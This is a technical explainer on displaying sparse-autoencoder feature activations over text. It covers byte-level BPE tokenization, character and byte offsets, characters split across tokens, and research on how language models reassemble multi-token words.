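# Mapping Feature Activations from Subword Tokens to Words and Characters

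## Features, tokens and words

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Much of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such networks, relies on pictures of text with some words coloured in. The colour marks where a feature, one internal quantity of the model, had a high value. Someone who finds colour on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", and almost nowhere else, will conclude that the feature stands for French cities.

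The model computes values for tokens, not for words or letters. Tokens are the units into which a separate program has already split the text. A token may be a word, part of a word, a word with the space before it, or part of a single Chinese character. Anyone who shows these values by colouring the text therefore has to convert token values into colours on characters. This is nearly trivial for common English words but awkward for rare names and most non-Latin scripts.

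### What a feature activation is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at position $t$ in a chosen layer is the model's state at that position, written $x_t$. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, the state holds 768 numbers.

Single entries of the state are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction spread over many neurons.

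A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes the activation of feature $i$ at position $t$:

$$f_i(x_t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x_t - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$ from the state and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_e$. Multiplying by row $i$ gives the match for feature $i$, which measures how far the shifted state points in that feature's direction. The encoder then adds the feature's bias from $b_e$, and ReLU replaces any negative sum with zero. If the match is 3.2 and the bias is −1.0, the activation is 2.2. If the match is 0.4, the sum is −0.6 and the activation is 0.

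The second half, the decoder, approximates the original state as a sum of feature directions, each weighted by its activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion states from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The usual public release for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features per layer position, 32 times the size of the state. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), each of these features has an automatic label and a page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features.

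Those labels come from the coloured text. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common procedure, which is to collect the examples on which a feature activates and ask an ordinary language model what they have in common. If the wrong characters are coloured, the label can be wrong too.

The strength of the colour also matters. One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Only 25% of the tokens where it was barely active were Arabic, compared with 98% of those where its activation was above 5. A display that showed only whether the feature was active would make the weak and doubtful cases look the same as the clear ones.

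### Bytes, code points and characters

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the international standard for text, gives each of roughly 150,000 characters a unique number called a code point. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the internet, represents each code point as one to four bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and most Chinese characters take three.

What a reader sees as one character can consist of several code points. In its annex on text segmentation, the Unicode Consortium (2025) uses "user-perceived character" for what people see as one unit, and "grapheme cluster" for the approximation that a program can compute. The letter g̈ consists of two code points, a plain g and a combining mark. The Korean syllable 각 can be stored as one code point or three, and looks the same either way.

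### How byte-pair encoding builds its tokens

Token boundaries follow statistics more than spelling or grammar. The most widely used tokenization method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), began in 1994 as a way to compress data. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to text because translation systems of the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle words outside them.

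The method starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. Then it counts again. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy dictionary of four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", with a dot to mark the end of each word:

| Step | Merge | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r · / w i d e r · |
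| 1 | r + · | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| 2 | l + o | lo w · / lo w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| 3 | lo + w | low · / low e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| 4 | e + r· | low · / low e s t · / n e w er· / w i d er· |

To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lower" is not in the dictionary, but the tokenizer splits it into "low" and "er·". That happens to be a sensible division, though the procedure isn't designed to produce one. With so little text, several pairs tie for most frequent, so even the order of merges is partly arbitrary. The final vocabulary contains the starting symbols plus one new symbol per merge, and a real tokenizer performs tens of thousands of merges.

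The most relevant variant here is byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 introduced. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues use the 256 possible bytes as starting symbols. These bytes can represent any text, and GPT-2's whole vocabulary is 50,257 tokens. Starting from code points would have required a base vocabulary of over 130,000 before any merges. However, merging bytes can stop partway through a character, so frequent characters become single tokens while rarer ones stay split into fragments that mean nothing on their own. Byte-level BPE is easy to confuse with a byte-level model, which doesn't use merged tokens.

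Radford and colleagues also found that plain merging wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore forbade merges across character categories, such as letters and punctuation, except for spaces. That exception is why so many tokens begin with a space.

In practice, a fixed pattern first splits the text into chunks, and BPE then merges only within each chunk. This normally limits a token to one word, though *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes newer variants, BoundlessBPE and SuperBPE, whose tokens can cover whole phrases. The other common subword schemes are WordPiece and the unigram language model. *SupraTok* (2025) names SentencePiece as a widely used toolkit for training both BPE and unigram tokenizers.

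### A sentence as a real tokenizer cuts it

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) prints the output of several of the company's tokenizers. The one called o200k_base, which belongs to the model GPT-4o, cuts "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens (␣ stands for a space):

`t` | `ikt` | `oken` | `␣is` | `␣great` | `!`

The tokenizer splits the software's name into three pieces, none of which is a meaningful part of the name, but keeps the two ordinary words whole, with their leading spaces. An older OpenAI tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism", which breaks up the prefix "anti-". The newer one also splits "establishment" into "est" and "ablishment". The same feature description may therefore have to fit different fragments in different models.

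In Japanese, token boundaries can also fall inside a character. The tokenizer o200k_base splits the greeting お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday") into eight tokens. The character 誕 takes three bytes, with the first two in one token and the third in the next. The following two characters, 生日, share a single token, although the Japanese word for birthday is 誕生日. This is presumably because 生日 is the Chinese word for birthday, which made the pair frequent enough to merge. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the same greeting into fourteen tokens.

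| Text, as cut in these examples | Bytes | Code points | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| ␣great | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 誕 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 生日 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

A display cannot assume that tokens are larger than characters, or smaller than words.

### What counts as a word

Most people looking at highlighted text think in words, so it would be convenient to colour all the tokens of a word together. In English, spaces show only roughly where words begin and end. *SuperBPE* (2025) points out that phrases such as "a lot of" and "search engine" work as single units of meaning despite their spaces.

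Contractions cause trouble in the other direction. The Unicode Consortium's default rules keep "can't" whole, but its annex calls the apostrophe ambiguous, since French "l'objectif" may count as two words. GPT-2's initial pattern, explained in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), splits "can't" into "can" and "'t", so no GPT-2 token can hold the whole contraction. A grammarian would more likely separate "n't". *Tokenization and Word Segmentation*, the linguistic guide for Universal Dependencies, a large collection of grammatically annotated texts, defines words by syntax, so Spanish "dámelo" is three words and French "au" is two, "à" and "le". The two words in "au" do not correspond to separate letters, so this definition is a poor basis for colouring text.

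Chinese is written without spaces between words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing Through Boundaries in Chinese Word Segmentation*, compared four established ways of dividing the same text and got 12,012, 10,703, 10,856 and 10,890 words. The highest count is about 12% above the lowest. Most of the disagreement concerns compounds and names. 天文台, "astronomical observatory", is one word under one scheme and two under another, "astronomy" plus "platform". The street name 中山南路 is either one word or three. Chen and colleagues report no shared standard for deciding which division is right. A tool that shows a feature's value "per word" in Chinese therefore relies on one of these schemes and should name it.

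### Where a value is computed and what caused it

Models of the GPT family work from left to right. They treat the probability of a text as a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To make this work, the attention step, which moves information between positions, only lets a position draw on itself and earlier ones. The state $x_t$ therefore depends on tokens $1$ to $t$ and on nothing later. (Some other models, such as BERT, do look in both directions.)

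The sentences "She walked to the bank of the river" and "She walked to the bank to cash a cheque" have the same tokens up to "bank", so the model's state and every feature activation at "bank" are also the same. The activation of a feature for riverbanks can differ between the two sentences only at later tokens, such as "river". A display that colours "river" and leaves "bank" white may therefore be accurate, although a reader would have marked "bank". The same restriction applies within a word. At the `t` of "tiktoken", the model has no access to the pieces that follow and has to combine them at a later position.

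A highlight shows where the model computed a feature's activation, but not which characters caused it. In "The capital of France is", a feature for Paris might be strongest at "is" because the model prepares its next prediction there. The highlight would then fall on "is", even though "capital" and "France" caused the activation.

The coloured token is also the trigger more often for some features than for others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured what share of a feature's total activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had more than half of their activation there. For these features, reading the coloured token as the trigger is probably close to right. But this measure too records only where activation lands, so a feature that always peaks on full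 stops would score high even if the sentence before the full stop caused it. For the remaining features, context clearly matters more. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) suggests that this is because, in later layers, attention has probably already gathered information from earlier tokens, including the earlier pieces of words that need several. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) observes that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions across a text rather than smoothly across neighbouring tokens.

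Finding which input tokens caused a feature to activate takes a separate calculation. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) works backwards from the features to the input, multiplying how much each feature changes with the state by how much the state changes with each input token, to score each token's contribution. These scores are also estimates, because they are based on the effect of very small changes, but they estimate each token's contribution, which many readers assume the colour already shows.

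A feature's effect on the model's output is distinct from its activation. Bricken and colleagues display the two separately, using background colour to show activation and underlines to mark the tokens that the model predicted better or worse when they switched the feature off.

### The task

The task is to assign each character in a text a colour strength, possibly zero, given the text's tokens and one activation $f_i(x_t)$ per token. The obvious rule gives each character the activation of the token that covers it. In "tiktoken is great!", this rule would colour the space before "great" along with the word, and if the feature fired only on `oken`, it would leave the first half of "tiktoken" uncoloured.

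The rule doesn't work for some characters. GPT-style tokenizers often split the Arabic letter ث into two tokens of one byte each, and the Arabic-script feature typically fires only on the second. A different feature in the same dictionary fires on the first. The letter therefore has two values for each feature, one of them usually zero, but the screen can show it in only one colour.

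## Finding the characters each token covers

Choosing a colour for ث requires a record that two tokens share the letter. In general, colouring text requires knowing exactly which part of the original string each token came from. Most tokenizer libraries can supply this as a pair of offsets, which give the position where the token starts and the position just after its last character. Offsets of (12, 14) cover characters 12 and 13, counting from zero.

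### From tokens to words

Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, a lesson from the company that publishes a widely used library for running open models, works through an example with BERT's tokenizer. Given "My name is Sylvain and I work at Hugging Face in Brooklyn.", the tokenizer splits the first name into four tokens:

| Token as printed | Offsets | Original text at those offsets |
|---|---|---|
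| S | (11, 12) | S |
| ##yl | (12, 14) | yl |
| ##va | (14, 16) | va |
| ##in | (16, 18) | in |

The marker ## means that the token continues a word. It isn't in the original text, so a display that prints the tokens themselves shows "S##yl##va##in". Cutting the original string at each token's offsets gives the right letters, and the same code works for tokenizers that use other markers.

To find which tokens belong to a word, a tool compares intervals. A token covering $[s, e)$ overlaps a word covering $[a, b)$ when each starts before the other ends:

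$$s < b \quad\text{and}\quad a < e$$

"Sylvain" covers [11, 18). The token `##yl` covers [12, 14) and overlaps the word, because 12 < 18 and 11 < 14. The next token, "and", covers [19, 22) and doesn't overlap it, because 19 is not less than 18. Intervals that only touch, such as [11, 12) and [12, 14), don't overlap, because an interval excludes its end position. Two overlapping intervals $[s, e)$ and $[a, b)$ share $\min(e, b) - \max(s, a)$ characters.

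The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Keep the original string exactly as it went into the tokenizer.
2. Request the offsets in the same call that produces the token numbers.
3. Convert all positions to one unit, either bytes or characters.
4. Mark the words in the original string and run the overlap test on tokens and words.
5. Cut the string at the offsets and check that the pieces rebuild it. Where two tokens share a character, run this check on bytes, or the character will appear twice.

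Hugging Face's library also numbers the words, which can replace step 4. But according to the library's *Encoding* reference documentation, these words are the chunks from the tokenizer's initial splitting. "I'll" is therefore one word for some tokenizers and two for others. Anyone comparing features across models should mark the words independently of the tokenizer.

Generated text has no original string to keep. One workaround is to decode the tokens and tokenize the resulting text again, requesting offsets. A user in the forum thread *Return_offsets_mapping when decoding* found that the second set of tokens does not always match the first. A model can write a word in pieces that its tokenizer would have merged, and the activations then no longer line up with the offsets. It is safer to compute positions from the bytes of the tokens the model produced. If token $t$ has $n_t$ bytes, it starts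 at byte $n_1 + \dots + n_{t-1}$ and ends $n_t$ bytes later.

### Units of position

Libraries report token positions in different units. TensorFlow's text tools return byte offsets, while Hugging Face's library returns character offsets to Python programs, although its underlying code can also compute byte offsets. JqzChandler (2025) proposed making the byte offsets available in Python after a team that needed to align two models' tokens found that repeated decoding was slow and gave wrong results in special cases.

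In "Zoë sat", the letter ë takes two bytes, so "sat" covers characters [4, 7) but bytes [5, 8). Converting between the two requires each character's starting byte, which TensorFlow's *tf.strings.unicode_decode_with_offsets* returns. A token covers a character if their byte intervals overlap, which is the same test used for words.

Programming languages add a third unit. JavaScript, Java and C# count the units of UTF-16, an encoding in which most characters take one unit and most emoji take two. AI Engineer gives positions for the string A👩‍💻B, whose middle symbol consists of a woman, an invisible joining character and a laptop:

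| Unit | Example language | Emoji | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | Python | [1, 4) | [4, 5) |
| UTF-16 units | JavaScript | [1, 6) | [6, 7) |
| UTF-8 bytes | Rust | [1, 12) | [12, 13) |

Researchers often compute activations in Python and draw the feature display in JavaScript. If the page uses Python's offsets unchanged, every highlight after this emoji lands two positions too early. The error would never appear in English test sentences without emoji. Researchers can avoid converting the offsets by splitting the text in Python and sending the browser the pieces instead of the positions.

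### What shifts the offsets

Some tokenizers alter the text before splitting it. They may convert it to lower case, strip accents or apply Unicode normalization, which replaces different encodings of the same visible text with a single one. The letter é has two such encodings:

| Form | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | é (U+00E9) | C3 A9 |
| Decomposed | e (U+0065) + combining accent (U+0301) | 65 CC 81 |

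The decomposed form of "café bar" has one more code point than the composed form, so "bar" covers [6, 9) instead of [5, 8). If a tool composes the text, computes offsets and applies them to the decomposed original, it highlights the space and "ba" instead of "bar". Each further accent shifts later highlights by one more position. According to Hugging Face's *Components*, the library tracks the alignment through its own normalization steps, so its offsets still refer to the input. It cannot track changes that the user's program made beforehand, so the first step is to keep the exact input string.

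BERT's tokenizer adds a special token at each end of the text. Neither token corresponds to any characters, and Hugging Face's library gives both the offsets (0, 0). This empty interval fails the overlap test for every word, so special tokens never colour any text. But a feature may be active on them, and a display that shows only the text will omit those activations.

A special token does cover characters when someone has typed it into the text. Debian's copy of *test_offsets.py*, a test file for OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken, contains a sentence with an end-of-text marker in the middle. The marker is one token, and it covers 13 characters, from offset 11 up to but not including offset 24.

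Libraries also differ on whether a token's interval includes its leading space. For "hello world", tiktoken starts the second token at 5, where the space is. According to Hugging Face's *Post-processors*, the company's byte-level BPE component trims spaces from the offsets by default, which would give (6, 11). Either choice works, but the rebuilding check has to allow for any trimmed spaces, and a tool that mixes the two libraries will draw highlights of different widths for the same token.

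Conversely, the first token of a text can include a space that the original string lacks. Hugging Face's *Pre-tokenizers* describes an option that inserts a space before the first word, so that the model treats "hello" as it would in the middle of a sentence. In the forum thread *Issues with offset_mapping values*, users reported wrong offsets when they used this option on text already split into words. One of them stopped using offsets and looked for the character Ġ at the start of each token instead.

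### The stand-in alphabet of byte-level BPE

In GPT-2's tokens, Ġ stands for a space. The tokenizer prints "hello world!" as `hello`, `Ġworld` and `!`, and many later tokenizers follow the same convention. The code that merges bytes operates on strings of visible characters and fails on spaces and control characters, so OpenAI assigned a visible character to stand in for each of the 256 bytes.

*Representation of Byte-Level Byte Pair Encoding Tokens* reproduces the code that maps each byte to a Unicode character. Of the first 256 code points in Unicode, 188 are visible characters, and the code maps the bytes with those numbers to those characters. It maps the other 68 bytes, in order, to the code points from 256 upwards. A space is byte 32 and becomes code point 288, which is Ġ.

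| Byte (hexadecimal) | Role | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | the letter t | t |
| 20 | space | Ġ |
| 0A | line break | Ċ |
| 09 | tab | ĉ |
| D8 | first byte of ث | Ø |
| AB | second byte of ث | « |

English text therefore looks almost normal in this alphabet, but ث appears as Ø«, and the Japanese phrase お問い合わせください ("please contact us") becomes a long run of accented Latin letters.

To reverse the alphabet, a program looks up the byte for each stand-in, joins the bytes of all the tokens, and decodes the result as UTF-8. *Turning a byte pair encoded string back to its surface form* shows why the lookup is necessary. A character's own number can't always serve as the byte, because stand-ins such as Ġ have numbers above 255. Subtracting 256 from those numbers recovers spaces and line breaks but not bytes 7F to A0, whose stand-ins are numbered only 162 higher than the bytes themselves.

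Many scripts replace Ġ with a space and leave the other stand-in characters unchanged. This is enough for plain English, but every accented letter, curly quotation mark and non-Latin word stays garbled. Reversing the full byte-to-character mapping recovers the original bytes exactly, even if the text contains a real Ġ, which is a letter of the Maltese alphabet. The tokenizer shows that letter's two bytes, C4 and A0, as Äł, so it can't be confused with the Ġ that stands for a space.

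### Characters split between tokens

The tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, splits about 60% of the characters in Unicode's main Chinese block, though most of these are rare. It has a separate token for each of the 8,105 characters on China's official list of characters in common use. *Representation of Byte-Level Byte Pair Encoding Tokens* counts 12,053 other characters in the block that the tokenizer splits into two tokens, and 438 that it splits into three.

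This affects English too. A feature dashboard from Apollo Research includes the word "Israel’s" with a curly apostrophe. The tokenizer splits the apostrophe's three bytes between two tokens, and the dashboard displays both tokens as �, with activations of 0.208 and 0.290.

That symbol is the Unicode replacement character, which decoders insert where bytes do not form valid text. It appears here because the program decoded each token separately. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, prove that decoding in pieces and decoding all at once can give different results. For ث:

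$$\text{decode}(\text{D8}) + \text{decode}(\text{AB}) = \text{��} \qquad \text{decode}(\text{D8 AB}) = \text{ث}$$

The same mistake, decoding each token separately, caused bugs in several programs that serve language models to users, including vLLM and SGLang. They sent out text token by token and corrupted characters that were split between tokens. Some token viewers decode this way on purpose. One published by Scott Logic, a software consultancy, substitutes � for incomplete characters so that they don't crash the program. This is reasonable in a tool for showing token boundaries, but readers of a feature display need to recognise the text, and � could be part of any character.

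A program can fix this by joining tokens until they form complete characters. In UTF-8, bytes 80 to BF only continue a character, so the program starts a new unit only when the next token begins with some other byte. For ث, the second token begins with AB, so the program joins it to the first, and the two together can be displayed as one letter.

This rule does not catch the decomposed é. If the e and its accent are in separate tokens, each decodes without error, because the accent's first byte, CC, begins a code point. No � appears, but the display would have to colour half a letter. The program therefore also has to keep grapheme clusters whole. These are the visible units that the Unicode Consortium defines. The graphemer library in Chromium's source code, for example, divides JavaScript strings into what people would call letters.

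Tokenizer libraries vary in how much they reveal about a split character. Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*, a hosted copy of the library's source, documents a function that returns only the start of each token. If the token begins partway through a character, the function gives the position of that character. The test file applies it to 我非常渴望与人工智能一起工作 ("I long to work together with artificial intelligence"), which has 14 characters and 17 tokens:

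0, 1, 2, **3, 3**, **4, 4**, 5, 6, 7, **8, 8**, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13

The repeated numbers mark 渴, 望 and 智, each split across two tokens. A tool that ends each token where the next begins would give the first token of 渴 the empty interval [3, 3) and lose its activation. The function also stops with an error if the tokens don't form valid text, which can happen when a saved excerpt begins or ends mid-character.

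Looking up tokens by character has a similar limitation. Hugging Face's library has a function that takes a character's position and returns the token containing it, and Docs.rs' *EncodingWithOffsets* describes a similar function in a Rust library. Both return a single token, even when the character belongs to two.

### Two features on one Arabic letter

Losing one half of a character can hide a feature completely. In the one-layer model Bricken and colleagues studied, the Arabic-script feature A/1/3450 (feature 3450 in dictionary 1 of model A) typically fires only on the second half of ث, and A/1/3399 is its counterpart for the first half.

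The effects of A/1/3450 suggest why. When the feature is active, the model is more likely to predict D8 or D9, the bytes that begin most Arabic letters. That prediction is useful at the end of a letter, when another may follow, but not after D8, when the next byte has to complete the current letter. This explanation is an inference from the feature's effects, and larger models may split this function among features differently.

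Suppose A/1/3450 has activations of 0 and 4 on the two tokens, and A/1/3399 has 3 and 0. What a reader sees then depends on the display:

| Display choice | A/1/3450 | A/1/3399 |
|---|---|---|
| Decode each token alone | � white, � coloured | � coloured, � white |
| Colour the letter by its first token | ث white | ث coloured |
| Colour the letter by its last token | ث coloured | ث white |
| Join the tokens and list both values | ث with 0, 4 | ث with 3, 0 |

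Decoding each token alone preserves the values, but neither a person nor a model writing an automatic label could tell that the character is Arabic. A program that colours the tokens in order can accidentally show only the last token's value, because each colour covers the previous one. A/1/3399 would then seem inactive on every split letter. Joining the tokens and listing both values keeps all the information, but showing them as a single colour still requires a rule for combining them.

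A white patch in Arabic text can come from a split character or from a token on which the feature did not fire. Bricken and colleagues found five places where A/1/3450 did not fire on the prefix ال, the Arabic equivalent of "the". A third feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs to see the token boundaries as well as the colours.

### Tokens that cover several words

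"Sylvain" is the simple case, where one word is split into several tokens. A single token can also contain several words. Qwen3's tokenizer, for example, has one token for 是一个, which means "is a" and contains at least two words. In English, single tokens for whole phrases come mainly from superword tokenizers. As Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) explain in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, SuperBPE works like ordinary BPE until its vocabulary reaches a chosen size, and then also merges across the boundaries of the initial chunks. One released version switches at 180,000 tokens and stops at 200,000, so up to 20,000 of its tokens may contain more than one word.

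If "a lot of" is one token, all three words overlap it, but the model computed only one activation. The offsets can't be used to work out how much of that activation belongs to "lot". An accurate display colours the phrase as one block, because colouring the three words separately suggests that each had its own activation.

Boundaries can also cross, so that neither unit fits inside the other, as with GPT-2's tokens for "can't" (rows) and a grammarian's division of it (columns):

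| | ca [0, 2) | n't [2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **can [0, 3)** | 2 characters shared | 1 character shared |
| **'t [3, 5)** | none | 2 characters shared |

The token "can" overlaps both words. If a feature for ability fires on it, the plain overlap test also assigns that activation to "n't". A tool can instead assign each token to the word it shares the most characters with, but this is a convention and is not evidence of how the model processed the word.

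A token can also combine whole characters with part of another. A string in the tiktoken test file consists of a space, the letter Ġ and the Chinese character 除. The tokenizer splits it into two tokens, one containing the space and half of Ġ, the other containing the rest of Ġ and all of 除. The library gives their starts as 0 and 1. In characters, the tokens cover [0, 2) and [1, 3), so they overlap at Ġ, but the starts alone don't show this.

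*The Chimeras of Tokenization* (Mitra, 2026) explains why such tokens are rare. A merge can join the end of one character to the start of another only if that pair is more frequent than the merges that would complete each character. A character is always at least as common as that character followed by a particular neighbour, so the completing merge normally happens first. Of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 344 are not valid text on their own. Of these, 128 are single bytes, and most of the rest are the beginning or end of one character.

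The exception Mitra identifies is a pair whose count adds up over many different characters. This probably explains some Tamil tokens in the same test file. Most Tamil letters begin with the bytes E0 AE, so a common vowel sign followed by those two bytes can occur more often than any one letter that might come next. The tokenizer has such a token, which contains the whole vowel sign ி and the first two of the next letter's three bytes.

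In the test word நடிகர் ("actor"), this token overlaps two visible letters. Its vowel sign belongs with the letter before it, forming டி, and its extra bytes belong to the next letter, க. A display that never splits a token or a visible letter has to colour டிக as one block, which covers four tokens. A display that colours டி and க separately has to use the shared token's activation for both.

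## Where a multi-token word shows its meaning

A display can colour the right characters and still mislead readers about which part of a word a neuron responds to. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, recall an early example of neurons that responded to "Libertarian" in a model whose tokenizer split the word into "Libert" and "arian". Neurons of this kind are typically active on the last piece, so a display leaves "Libert" white and colours "arian". A reader would probably conclude that the neurons respond to the ending and expect the same colour in "vegetarian" and "librarian", and might also think that "Libert" played no part. Both conclusions are wrong if the neurons respond to the whole word.

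The colour falls at the end because a GPT-style model can use only the current and earlier pieces when it processes each piece. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. At "Space", the text might still go on to "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so information about Seattle can enter only at "Needle". Colour can appear before the last piece if the earlier pieces are enough to identify the name, as "The", "E" and "iff" may be for the Eiffel Tower.

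Researchers call the model's internal combining of pieces detokenization. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with decoding tokens back into text.

### From compound-word neurons to an inner lexicon

Feucht and colleagues recount that researchers in 2022 found neurons in early layers that fired on the last tokens of multi-token words, compound words and famous names. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a more systematic search in Pythia, a family of open models. The search covered 21 two-word compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The aim was to find neurons that fire on the whole compound but not when either word is paired with a different one.

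Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider body of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron for "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a label based on those examples would miss prime factors entirely. Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, which suggests that the compound has a direction spread over several neurons. Sparse autoencoders are used to find such directions.

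In 2024, two groups studied the model's whole state instead of single neurons. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify nearby tokens from the state at each position in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers, for "Star" and even for "Wars", the token at that position. Accuracy did not fall this way at "Star". It did at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

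Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the literal tokens with a representation of the whole item. A failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier can no longer extract the information, so some of it may survive in another form. Erasure is also a poor detector of words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out units in Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the units they recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but only 5% of those from Llama-3-8b were. The method missed most such words in both models.

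Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the state at the last piece represents the whole word. They split words that are normally one token ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the state at the last piece with the input embeddings of the model's vocabulary. In Llama2-7B, the original word was the closest match for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer.

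Words that the tokenizer actually splits have no vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the state at the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. The model produced the right word 64% of the time from states at layers 5 to 7, and it reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), which extends this method for adding words to a vocabulary, notes that the original vocabulary experiments tested only the last token. Some of the remaining words may have been readable at an earlier piece, while the model may never have combined the pieces of others into a single representation.

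The earlier pieces of a word seem to hold much less information about it than the last piece. Kaplan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real words from nonwords made of shuffled pieces. It reached 89% accuracy from the last piece but only 61% from the second-to-last.

They describe two stages. In the first few layers, attention collects information from the word's earlier pieces. The feedforward network (MLP), which processes each position separately, then supplies the word. When they removed only the MLP outputs that matched the full word, the share of words they could read from the state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random barely changed that share. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% after random removals and 41% after targeted ones.

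Kamoda and colleagues found signs of the attention stage in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text. They divided the first layer's attention scores into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. In head 7, one of several attention units that work in parallel in that layer, the token part of the score for "iens" is highest with "sap" and second highest with "Al", out of the whole vocabulary. These pairs make "sapiens" and "Aliens". The position parts are higher for nearby tokens, which helps to bring neighbouring pieces together.

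GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" differently, into "Liber" and "tarian", and head 4 links those two pieces. The analysis covers only the first layer of one model and does not explain how the model avoids merging a complete word with its neighbour.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues examined sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models at the last token of the names of players, films, cities and songs. They found one feature that is active on names the model knows facts about, and another that is active on unfamiliar names such as "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player. Increasing the second feature in the smaller chat model made the model refuse to answer nearly every question about unknown names. A feature on the last token can therefore concern the whole name and affect what the model does. But Ferrando and colleagues selected these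 features by their activation on last tokens, so the result doesn't show that such features are inactive on earlier ones.

GPT-2 splits the names "Beatrice" and "Bartholomew" into two or three tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) concludes that looking for one feature per name works less well for such names, because the representation is spread across several token positions.

### Inside the word factory

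Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced detokenization to particular components. They began with 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole, and ran each one through the model both as a single token and in two pieces. The single-token run serves as a reference because it shows the state the model reaches when it has no pieces to combine.

Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two runs:

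$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert}$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ is the state at the last piece and $h_{\text{whole}}$ is the state at the unsplit word. Both come from layer 30, the second-to-last of the model's 32 layers, which Busigin and Pinter count from zero. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The measure tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. The model's top next-token prediction after the split word matched its prediction after the unsplit word for 78% of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

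Reconstruction can fail badly. If "advanced" arrives as "ad + vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as for the whole word, including "technology". If it arrives as "advance + d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A person would probably have chosen the second split, since it separates the verb from its ending. Other words show the same problem, though Busigin and Pinter picked these from the most extreme cases:

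| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity | Top prediction after the failed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 | ights |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 | ation |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 | ie |

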